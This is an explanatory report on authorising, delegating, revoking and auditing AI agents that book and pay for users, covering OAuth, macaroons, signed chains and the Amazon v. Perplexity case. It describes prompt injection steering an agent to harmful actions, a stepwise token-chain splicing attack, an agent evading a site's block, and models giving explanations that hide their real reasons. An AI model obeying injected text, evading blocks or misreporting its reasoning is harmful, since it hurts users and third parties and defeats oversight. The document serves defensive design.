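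An agent that asks its user less often needs broader permission in advance. The usual compromise is to let the agent act alone within set limits and ask about anything outside them. South and colleagues would have software approve what a rule clearly allows, refuse what it clearly forbids, and ask the user about the rest. Blackburn and colleagues would also require asking the user before the agent pays someone new, spends more than the limit, or uses a payment method that can't be reversed. Ana's agent, for example, could buy a ticket for less than 200 euros from rail.example without asking her again, but message her phone if the only refundable ticket costs 210.

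Many agents ask for confirmation in their own chat window, but Kasselman and colleagues say that a click there must not count as authorisation by itself. The agent has to send the request to the authorisation server, which prompts Ana directly and records her decision. Otherwise, a faulty or hijacked agent could show her one price and report that she approved another. The extra step is worthwhile for a payment but would be tiresome for every search.

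### Taking a permission back

Suppose Ana's meeting moves online on Thursday and she no longer needs the ticket. She can tell the agent to stop, but if it has malfunctioned or an attacker controls it, she needs a way to withdraw the permission without its help. With OAuth, she would log in to the railway's authorisation server and remove the agent from her list of connected programs. What happens next depends on how the booking service checks tokens:

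- If it asks the authorisation server about every token, the withdrawal works at the agent's next request.
- If it checks the signature by itself, the token works until it expires. A ten-minute token leaves the agent up to ten minutes to buy the ticket.
- If it subscribes to revocation notices, it can stop accepting the token as soon as the notice arrives.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials. Their draft requires a service that receives a revocation notice to stop using the token, but subscribing to these notices is optional. When a purchase is large or irreversible, the railway should check that the token is still valid just before taking payment, because even ten minutes would give a thief enough time to use a stolen token.

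Permission is harder to withdraw if Ana has used the same agent for a hotel and a taxi, because each company's server may have issued its own token. *OAuth Mission* addresses this problem within one authorisation server by tying every token to a record of the approved task. Once Ana cancels the task, the server stops issuing tokens for it, but a service that doesn't check the task's status may still accept a token issued earlier. Constant checks would raise the same problem as OCSP whenever the server is down.

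A mandate signed on Ana's phone has no authorisation server behind it by default. Deleting it from her phone doesn't affect any copy the agent holds. To withdraw the mandate, someone has to publish that it is withdrawn, and the railway or the bank has to check. A short expiry time helps, but Ana gave her agent until Friday because she wanted it to wait for a good fare.

Even if Ana hasn't withdrawn her permission, a valid token doesn't show that her agent is still following her instructions. An agent that has misunderstood her, or is obeying instructions hidden in a web page, presents the same token as one doing what she asked. The railway can enforce the token's limits, so narrower limits reduce the damage such an agent can do there.

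## What happens when one agent passes the work to another?

Ana's agent gives the job of finding seats to the agent at seats.example, which contacts the railway directly. Suppose rail.example shows its timetable to anyone, but lets only authorised agents see a customer's discounted fares and hold a seat for ten minutes. The seat-finding agent then needs part of Ana's permission. It should be able to search for seats and hold one, but not pay.

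*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes the danger as a "transitive delegation problem". The last agent in a chain can authenticate correctly while its action no longer has any connection to what the user approved. To avoid this, the railway needs to check that:

- Ana gave the permission to courier.example, which passed it to seats.example
- neither step widened it
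- every permission in the chain is still valid

*SentinelAgent* (2026) formally defines such a chain as a list of tokens, each naming a sender and a recipient. The first sender must be a human user, the recipient of each token must be the sender of the next, and each token must contain a hash of the one before it. The hash stops seats.example from attaching its token to someone else's chain. But a chain could meet all these conditions even if each token granted broader permissions than the last, so the narrowing of permissions (attenuation) needs a separate check.

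In *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, the verifying software starts at the last token and works back to the first. For each token, it checks the signature, compares the limits with those of the parent token and looks for a revocation. It never relies on the result of an earlier check.

Comparing limits is hard because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one token allows "reserve" and the next allows "hold-seat", software can't tell which is broader unless someone has defined both. In *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, an individual draft sent to the IETF, Sweeney (2026) has a central server make the comparison and requires each new permission to be a strict subset of its parent. Read literally, that rule would prevent an agent from passing on its full permission,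 even if the next agent needs all of it.

### What OAuth records about earlier agents

In an OAuth token exchange, the agent sends login.rail.example a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which identifies the agent that will act. The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.rail.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "search-fares hold-seat",
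  "act": {
    "sub": "https://seats.example/agent",
    "act": { "sub": "https://courier.example/agent" }
  },
  "exp": 1796386200
}
```

The outer "act" entry names the agent making the request, and the entry nested inside it names the previous agent. A longer chain has more layers, with the earliest agent innermost.

Jones and colleagues call the earlier agents "informational only", so the booking service must consider only the current actor and the token's main entries when it decides whether to allow a request. If the railway had blocked courier.example for abuse, its booking service could not use the inner entry to turn away a subagent working for that company. The railway would have to refuse the exchange at its authorisation server instead.

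The nested entries also don't limit an agent's authority. The authorisation server may give seats.example a narrower scope than courier.example had, but the standard doesn't require it to. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the authority that passes along it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add that the record omits the limits set at each step, and that the authorisation server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent.

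### A chain that nobody approved

A dishonest agent in the middle can exploit this. An unsigned write-up sent to the OAuth working group in February 2026, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, explains how. Suppose refunds.example runs an agent that the railway trusts to cancel tickets for other customers, and seats.example has turned dishonest:

1. seats.example obtains a credential for the refund agent, either from a carelessly kept log or because the two companies are working together.
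2. It asks login.rail.example for an exchange, with Ana's token as the subject token and the refund agent's credential as the actor token.
3. The server verifies each signature separately. The standard doesn't require it to check that the two tokens belong to the same task.
4. The server issues a genuine token that names the refund agent as acting for Ana.

If the railway decides only by the token's scope, the attacker gains little, because the token still allows only searching and holding. But if the railway gives the refund agent extra powers because of who runs it, the attacker may be able to cancel Ana's other tickets. The rule about earlier actors doesn't prevent this, because the refund agent is now the current actor.

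The write-up says that such a chain never occurred. That is true if seats.example stole the credential. If the companies cooperated, seats.example did pass on Ana's permission, and the problem is that neither Ana nor courier.example had allowed it to. The write-up rates the weakness as critical for systems that rely on the chain, but it argues from the text of the standard and reports no attack on a working server. Its real-world example, a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, is related but isn't a splice. In that case, a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from.

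The token exchange standard already contains a partial remedy, an entry called "may_act" that names who may act next. If Ana's token named only seats.example, the server could reject the refund agent. But someone must know the next agent in advance, which is awkward when an agent chooses its helpers halfway through a task. The remedy also fails if an attacker has taken over the agent that the token names.

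Another remedy is a signed receipt for each step. In Sweeney's draft, the central server signs a statement that identifies the old and new tokens, both agents and the reduced permission. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three structures for authorising such a record when the agents belong to different companies. With a signed list or a chain of hashes, only the receiving company authorises the link, so a thief with seats.example's key could record a job that courier.example never gave to seats.example. The third structure requires both companies to sign, so the thief would need both keys.

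### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the server that issued it. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions, called caveats, and one signature. The signature is a keyed hash, computed from the data and a secret key. Nobody can compute the signature without the key, or work out the key from the signature.

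With two restrictions, the railway's macaroon for Ana's errand would look like this:

```
s0 = keyed_hash(secret, "errand 4471")
s1 = keyed_hash(s0, "price below 200 EUR")
s2 = keyed_hash(s1, "action is search or hold")
```

1. The railway chooses a secret for the errand and computes s0. It uses s0 as the key for the next hash, which covers Ana's price limit, and gets s1.
2. It gives courier.example the errand number, the price limit and s1. It keeps the secret and s0 to itself.
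3. courier.example adds the second restriction, using s1 as the key, and gets s2. It gives seats.example the errand number, both restrictions and s2, but not s1.
4. seats.example sends all of this with its request. The railway looks up the secret, recomputes the three values and compares the last one with the s2 it received. If they match, it checks the request against both restrictions.

Suppose seats.example wants to buy a ticket. If it deletes the second restriction, the railway's calculation ends at s1, which doesn't match s2. To make the shorter macaroon valid, seats.example would need s1, the key that produced s2, and it can't recover s1 from s2. Changing "search or hold" to "buy" also fails, because it changes the hash.

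seats.example can add a limit by using s2 as the key to compute s3 for "route is Lyon to Paris", then pass the result to yet another agent. It could also add "action is buy", but that wouldn't permit purchases, because a request must satisfy every restriction in the list and an earlier one allows only a search or a hold.

The railway therefore never has to work out which of two permissions is narrower, which solves half of the vocabulary problem. It must still understand each restriction and should refuse any it doesn't recognise, so courier.example has to write its limits in the railway's terms.

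However, courier.example doesn't have to add a limit. If it hands over s1, seats.example can do everything courier.example can. A macaroon also doesn't normally record who added which restriction, so on its own it proves that authority narrowed but not which agents held it.

A restriction can also require confirmation from someone else. For example, courier.example could require a fresh statement from its own server that Ana's errand is still on. The railway has no key for checking that server's statements, so courier.example generates one. It encrypts one copy for its server and another with the macaroon's current signature, then embeds both in the new restriction. The server signs its statement with that key. The railway can recompute the signature, decrypt its copy of the key and check the statement. seats.example receives only the next signature in the chain, so it can't decrypt the key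 and forge the statement.

### Chains that strangers can check

Only the issuer can verify a macaroon made from keyed hashes. Checking it requires the secret, and anyone with the secret could create a macaroon with any restrictions they liked. So seats.example can't tell whether the macaroon it received is genuine until it tries to use it. Birgisson and colleagues concede that macaroons have no real advantage over older public-key systems except efficiency and ease of adoption.

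In a public-key version, the railway signs a statement that the holder of key A may buy one ticket below 200 euros, and courier.example holds key A. To bring in seats.example, courier.example creates key B and uses key A to sign a second statement that lets the holder of key B only search and hold. seats.example can't discard the second statement and use the first alone, because the first doesn't mention key B. Anyone with the railway's public key can verify the whole chain, so seats.example can check it before starting work.

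This used to take much more computing time. On the server Birgisson and colleagues used, computing a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds. Making an RSA signature, then the usual public-key kind, took 458 microseconds, checking one took 27 microseconds, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds.

More recent figures suggest that public-key chains are fast enough for agents. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a protocol for agents built on Biscuit, a token format that uses such chains. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a working multi-agent system using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. That implies a total of about 2.7 seconds, so no user would notice the difference. The protocol also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, and only its chained tokens caught attempts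 to exceed the permitted chain length or evade the audit record. Prakash designed the protocol being tested, so the speed figures are more informative than the perfect score, which covers only the attacks in the test.

Processing load can still matter to a very busy service. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues recommend that a service handling many thousands of requests a second use random strings that it looks up in a table. They prefer signed certificates where connections are unreliable, because these let an agent delegate offline.

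| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Public-key chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the permission | The authorisation server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Who can check the result | Services that trust the server | The issuer | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Cost of another step | A request to the server | One keyed hash | A signature, and often a new key pair |
| What the site learns about the agents | The current one, and often earlier ones | Nothing, unless a restriction names them | Their keys, and any names they add |
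| Cancelling the whole errand | The server may have to cancel each token | The issuer deletes the secret | Every site that checks the chain must find out |

### Cancelling a chain

Suppose Ana cancels courier.example's permission while seats.example is still doing its task. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Whether cancelling the first also cancels the second depends on the implementation, so seats.example's token might keep working until it expires.

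The railway can revoke a macaroon by deleting the secret for errand 4471. It can then no longer verify any signature that depends on that secret, so every copy stops working at once, including copies the railway didn't know existed. Cutting off only seats.example is harder. The railway would need a list of blocked macaroons. Alternatively, if courier.example had added a requirement that it confirm the errand is still on, it could stop confirming.

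South describes revocation along a chain as largely unsolved. It is hardest when agents have passed tokens on offline and no single server has a record of where they all are. One stopgap is to limit how many times an agent can use a token, which caps the damage while the revocation spreads. For seats.example, ten searches and one hold might be enough.

Sweeney's draft avoids offline delegation. A delegation server stores Ana's credentials, issues a token for each step and contacts websites itself, so the agents never hold the credentials. When Ana cancels, the server must invalidate the token within one second and everything derived from it within five. Tokens can last an hour at most, and the draft recommends 15 minutes. Sweeney gives no measurements to show that a large system can meet these requirements.

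If the server fails, all its users' agents stop, and an intruder could reach the accounts of everyone who stored credentials there. At an ordinary website, the server makes the request with Ana's stored credential, so the request would not show rail.example that courier.example or seats.example was involved. Ana could cancel quickly, but the railway would learn less about the chain than it does from nested "act" entries. Sweeney leaves for future work a version that shows the site the current agent and its limits.

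### Companies with no server in common

Token exchange is simplest when one authorisation server can identify everyone involved. For other cases, the IETF's OAuth group has written a specification, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. It uses signed grants like those Kasselman and colleagues describe. Each boundary between domains requires a new exchange, so each server still has to trust the one before. According to Sweeney, the IETF approved the specification for publication in 2026, but it carries identity across each boundary without restricting what the next agent may do.

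The railway has to take less on trust if the chain begins with the railway's own macaroon or signature. It can check that it issued the original permission to Ana's agent and that each later step only narrowed it. It doesn't need to judge whether seats.example is trustworthy, or even be able to look it up. If the chain began with a signature from Ana's phone, the railway would first have to establish whose key that was.

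Bucci and colleagues argue that responsibility can work in the same way, without identities that everyone recognises. If Dave misuses permission that came from Alice through Bob and Carol, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob turns to Carol, and Carol turns to Dave. Ana's railway would complain to courier.example, which would deal with seats.example. This is plausible if each company has a contract with the next. Bucci and colleagues admit that it gets harder when the companies have no direct relationship, as often happens with subcontractors.

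A full list of names also has a drawback, because it would show the railway which suppliers courier.example uses. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to handle a chain, including showing the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. The railway might accept the shortest form for a seat search and ask for more of the chain before a purchase.

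### The confused deputy

Even if nobody forges or steals anything, a party with broad authority can use that authority for the wrong person. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Bucci and colleagues give the classic example of a service that translates program files. It runs with Bob's permissions, and users tell it which file to read and where to write the result. Alice tells it to write its output to log.txt, which Bob has permission to change but she doesn't. The service overwrites the file and destroys the billing records in it.

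seats.example could make the same mistake. Suppose the railway has given it one powerful token for managing the held seats of all its customers. A message that claims to concern Ana's trip asks it to release hold 8812, which is Tom's. seats.example uses its own token, the railway sees a valid request from a known company, and Tom loses his seat. A complete record of who called whom wouldn't have prevented this.

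The request should carry authority over the particular thing it names. seats.example should use the narrow permission it received for Ana's errand, which doesn't cover hold 8812, instead of its own powerful token. Bucci and colleagues warn that a capability token doesn't ensure this by itself. If Ana's token covered ten bookings and the agent named one of them separately, the same confusion could occur among the ten. The agent should first derive a token that covers only the booking it means to change.

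AI agents are especially easy to confuse because they read instructions and data in the same form. A sentence hidden in a hotel's web page might lead seats.example's agent to treat releasing hold 8812 as part of its job. Otsuka and colleagues note that tools on a Model Context Protocol server share the server's privileges, so a harmless-looking request can trigger a sensitive action. Keeping credentials away from the agent, as in Sweeney's draft, prevents their theft but not this kind of misuse.

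### Why a ban on passing work along fails

The railway could forbid agents to delegate, but Bucci and colleagues consider such bans harmful. Under a ban, courier.example could still share its key with seats.example or relay the requests through its own servers. The railway would then see only courier.example, even though a second company was still involved. Limits on the length of a chain, such as the maximum of five steps that Sweeney recommends, keep honest chains manageable but have the same weakness, because an agent can hide a step by relaying requests.

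Email had a similar problem. SPF and DMARC made little allowance for the forwarders and mailing lists people already used, and ARC and DKIM2 came later to fix this. DKIM2 requires each forwarder to match an address the previous server sent to. This closely resembles the condition in *SentinelAgent* that each recipient must be the next sender.

Email forwarding differs from this case in two ways. ARC failed between strangers partly because any forwarder could start an intact chain with a false claim, but seats.example can't create a macaroon that begins with the railway's secret. A DKIM2 receiver can undo a mailing list's edits and recover what the author wrote, but the railway has no original to recover because seats.example writes a new request. The railway can check only whether that request falls within the permission.

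Agent developers also have an advantage that email's engineers lacked, because sites don't yet have an older standard to replace. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard traces a chain of several agents back to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds early agreement that such a standard should preserve the chain and narrow authority at each step, but bases this on only a few proposals. A railway that opens its booking service to agents before such a standard exists could at least issue tokens whose authority the holder can narrow. Otherwise the easiest way for courier.example to use a subagent will be to share its own token, including the power to pay.

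## Who answers when an agent does harm, and what would show it?

Suppose courier.example's agent buys Ana a ticket for 190 euros. The price is within her limit, but the fare isn't refundable. Then her meeting moves online, and the railway keeps her money.

Attribution is about whether the purchase counts as Ana's own act, and liability is about who has to bear the loss. A court could hold Ana to her contract with the railway and then order courier.example to pay her back. Both findings depend on evidence, so a party that is in the right can still lose if it can't prove its case.

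Suppose the mistake began with one word. The railway calls the fare "flexible", meaning that passengers may change trains, and seats.example passed it on to courier.example as refundable. Each party then has an argument:

- Ana asked for a refundable ticket. She could argue against the railway that nobody had authority to buy her anything else, and against courier.example that it failed to do the job she gave it.
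- courier.example could blame seats.example for the wrong label. Its terms of service may also limit what it owes its customers.
- seats.example could answer that the railway chose an ambiguous word, and that it has no contract with Ana anyway.
- rail.example could argue that it sold exactly the ticket in the order, and that anyone could have read the fare conditions.

### Contracts made by software

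American law has long accepted that software can make a contract. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Section 9 of the uniform act allows any kind of proof of attribution, including proof that a security procedure worked, so a valid signature would help the railway.

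The uniform act gives Ana little help with the mistake itself. Section 10 lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's software, but Ana's own agent made this error.

Agency law, which governs people and companies that act for others, is more useful. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US case law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take the action. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that it may act for the principal. Apparent authority protects outsiders from private instructions they had no way of knowing.

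The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool that can't be an agent in this legal sense. But courier.example is a company, and a court might treat it as Ana's agent and seats.example as its subagent. It had no actual authority to buy a non-refundable ticket. Whether it had apparent authority depends largely on what the railway could see.

If the agent logged in as Ana, the railway saw an ordinary order from a customer, and the contract probably binds her. If the agent instead presented a token that allowed only refundable fares, the railway was told her limit and could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had wider authority. A precise token could therefore protect Ana even where the booking software fails to enforce it. This also gives the railway a reason to refuse such tokens, because selling to an anonymous browser carries no comparable risk.

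The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) generally attributes a program's actions to the person who uses the program. But the other party can't rely on an action if they knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The model law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Two changes in 2026 affect liability, though neither would decide Ana's case. Since 1 January, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A claimant must still prove the rest of the case. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December, treats software as a product. It compensates for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for the price of a useless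 ticket.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading court decision on whose act it is when an agent visits a website concerns hacking law. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for its user. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's complaint. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent from it, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data.

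Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had permitted.

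Her ruling applied *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this precedent a platform may withdraw a company's access even if users willingly gave that company their passwords. If the company continues to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter, that access is unauthorised. No court had previously applied the rule to AI agents.

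The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. But it never took effect, because Chesney suspended it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

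On 4 August 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and "access" to mean entering a computer system. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help.

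This conclusion depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the design as the court understood it:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the user's browser.

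On this account, Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, whereas in *Power Ventures* the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the earlier court focused on authorisation and assumed there had been access. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension that collected data already on the user's computer did not access Meta's servers. The Assistant does much more than that extension, but it has the same separation between the two companies' servers.

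The judges also read the statute narrowly because the CFAA is a criminal law, and courts resolve real doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, customers might have committed a crime by shopping with an AI browser. The Californian claim failed too because, although that statute defines access more broadly, it still applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

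Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, and the court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

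Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the appeal. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that the first panel had reviewed the injunction under the wrong standard, and that its ruling should not dominate an area with so little case law. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the district court.

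### Who entered, and who decided?

Perplexity argued that the only relevant access was by Comet's users, and compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a shopper's address and card number. The EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, also says that users operate the tool. Their best point is that Amazon's customers are allowed to access their own accounts. If a shop could make a customer's choice of software a computer crime, it could outlaw a browser it disliked or a program that helps blind people shop.

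Amazon's best point is that the Assistant does far more than a browser. A model on Perplexity's servers processes the page and selects the next action, and the customer may not be watching. Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Amazon also argues that businesses that make purchases for other companies' customers should do so openly and accept a refusal, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants.

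On the hacking statute, Perplexity has the better argument, because the customer is letting a helper into her own account. But deciding who accessed the site doesn't decide who is liable for what happens there. If the Assistant orders the wrong item, the customer's browser placed the order, but Perplexity's model made the mistake. A court could accept both findings and still make Perplexity pay.

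### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They assessed only Amazon's chance of winning, on limited evidence, and it is now disputed whether Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, the central fact in the case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If the servers did contact Amazon's directly, the court's August reasoning no longer fits the case.

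Agents that run on their operator's machines are a separate matter. Meta's agent Muse runs in virtual machines inside Meta's infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*). Like courier.example's agent, it reaches the shop without going through a customer's computer. That design looks more like *Power Ventures*, and Cooley warns that it carries more risk. No appeals court has yet decided such a case. When Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, it relied on its Conditions of Use instead of hacking law.

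The Ninth Circuit expressly left Amazon free to regulate its customers through those conditions. It is less clear whether the conditions help against an operator. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the rules on agents apply to Amazon's users, so any breach would be the customer's. Amazon presumably does not want to sue its customers, though it could close their accounts.

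Contract claims can succeed even when hacking claims fail. LinkedIn lost before the Ninth Circuit when it tried to stop hiQ, a company that scraped public profiles, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. However, hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms, and an agent's operator may never agree to a site's terms.

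Other claims remain possible, including unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, here a server. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case between Ticketmaster and RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, even though the brokers seem to have run the software themselves, with RMG relaying some requests. Goldman also asks what happens to users if the software company isn't responsible, and doubts that there is an easy answer.

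Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to also encourage developers to run agents through users' own browsers and devices. That would make authentication harder, since sites find these agents the hardest to identify.

### Which records would settle Ana's dispute?

Ana first needs proof of what she allowed, ideally a permission that she signed, such as a payment mandate.

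The messages that followed matter as much. Suppose each company signs what it sends, and each recipient returns a signed receipt containing a hash of what it received. Both sides keep both signatures, so neither can change its copy or plausibly deny the exchange. A court or a bank could then compare three documents:

| Ana's permission | Report from seats.example | The railway's offer | Likely source of the mistake |
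|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable only | Refundable | Not refundable | seats.example |
| Refundable only | Not refundable | Not refundable | courier.example |
| Refundable only | Refundable | Refundable | The railway, if it issued a different fare |
| Nothing about refunds | Not refundable | Not refundable | Ana's wording, or courier.example's translation of it |

In Ana's case, the railway's offer contained only the word "flexible". The records would clear up everything except what that word means. They would also show whether courier.example had received the full fare conditions before it paid. If it had, it could have caught the error.

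Receipts cover only messages between companies. An investigator needs courier.example's own log to learn what happened inside the company, but a log proves little if someone can rewrite it, as the DigiNotar intrusion showed. Courier.example could keep an append-only log, like those of Certificate Transparency, and send the latest hash to an outsider every hour. It could still write a false entry in the first place, or leave one out, so investigators would need the other companies' receipts to check the log.

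The records also need to identify which copy of the agent acted. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as its model. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information about the instance, including whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most justified where a system can have a large effect, as in financial transactions.

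An instance identifier on the order would identify the relevant part of courier.example's log and let the railway block one copy of the agent instead of all of them. Courier.example could also check whether every copy that used seats.example that day had made the same mistake, which would suggest a faulty data feed rather than an error by one copy. But the operator assigns the identifiers, so a dishonest operator could reuse or invent them.

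No common format for such records exists yet. The IETF gave the subject a 90-minute session, called AUDIT, at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, where engineers discuss whether a problem deserves a working group. The agenda included an architecture overview on the difference between logging (recording events as they happen) and auditing (examining the records afterwards). Three short talks covered end users, companies that set up cloud services, and the audio and text that an agent works from.

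Half an hour of the session was set aside for open discussion of the scope and a draft charter. The chairs barred presentations of proposed solutions, so the session could not produce a format. It also could not create a working group, because the IETF's steering group must first approve a charter. The agenda lists several existing related efforts, including OAuth and SCITT, a group that standardises signed statements in append-only logs. A new group might therefore need to do little more than define which events to record.

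### Records rarely show why

Complete records would prove that courier.example's key signed an order for a non-refundable fare, but not whether the model misinterpreted "flexible", followed text hidden in a web page, or failed to follow Ana's instruction for no discernible reason.

Saving everything the model read would help, because an investigator could then find the hidden text. Rerunning the model on the same material may not help, since its output can differ. The model's own explanation is also doubtful evidence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) pushed models towards particular answers, for example by giving them sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models often followed the pattern and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention it.

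Often the reason an agent did harm doesn't matter. If courier.example promised to buy only refundable tickets and its agent bought a non-refundable one, it broke that promise whatever the cause. The cause matters more if Ana has to prove that the company was careless, or if courier.example wants to recover the money from whoever planted the text. Keeping more information for such cases also means that the railway and the operator know more about Ana.

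### When the operator can't pay

A name and a signature are of little use to Ana if courier.example has no money or is in a country where she can't realistically sue. Few people would hire a foreign lawyer to recover 190 euros. Even an identified company in a country with working courts may be unable to pay. DigiNotar was one, and it went bankrupt less than a month after the attack on it became public.

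One solution is insurance. An insurer would pay Ana and could charge careless operators more, but it needs a history of losses to set its prices, and there is hardly any for agents. Losses could also arrive together, since a single faulty update might make a million agents misread fares in the same week.

An operator could instead leave a deposit with a third party, which would pay users or sites after a successful claim. This covers small losses and makes it expensive for an operator to abandon one domain for another. But a deposit of 10,000 euros would cover only 52 tickets like Ana's, and a deposit large enough to cover a widespread failure would keep small operators out.

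The law could also make the operator liable to its user for its agent's mistakes, including those of any subagent it chose. Ana would claim from courier.example, which would recover the money from seats.example if it could. That seems fairer than leaving her to find out which company misread a word, since courier.example picked seats.example and can insist on a contract. The rule would need an exception for unclear instructions, or operators would have to pay for their users' carelessness.

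The rule has a gap when users run the agent themselves. If Ana installs an open-source agent such as Browser Use on her own laptop, she is both user and operator, and can claim from nobody except perhaps the developers or the company that supplies the model. Strict liability for hosted agents would give companies another reason to move their software onto customers' machines. To prevent that, the rule would have to hold liable whoever controls the agent's decisions, so that a company that controls each click from its servers stays liable even when the clicks happen in Ana's browser.

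## How much must a site learn about the person behind an agent?

If courier.example has to pay for its agent's mistakes, the railway has less need to know who Ana is. It can complain to the company and leave the company to find the customer. Most sites still want to know more about the customer, and some of their reasons are good.

### What sites lose when they can't see the user

One of courier.example's million customers might use the agent to hold hundreds of seats and never pay for any. The railway sees all million as a single visitor, so it can either block them all, including Ana, or tolerate the abuse. Refunds are difficult too, because staff want to know that the person asking for the money is the one who paid. Sites also like to recognise regular customers, and many depend on income from the advertisements and upgrades they show to visitors.

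Cloudflare made the sites' case in its position paper of 5 November 2026, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. It lists 14 problems, nearly all of which fall on sites, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). Cloudflare's paper deals mainly with agents that run on their operators' machines, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. These are intermediaries, like a VPN, which relays a person's traffic and hides their network address. A site could block VPNs and ask people to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that this approach stops working once most traffic comes from agents, but it doesn't say when that will happen.

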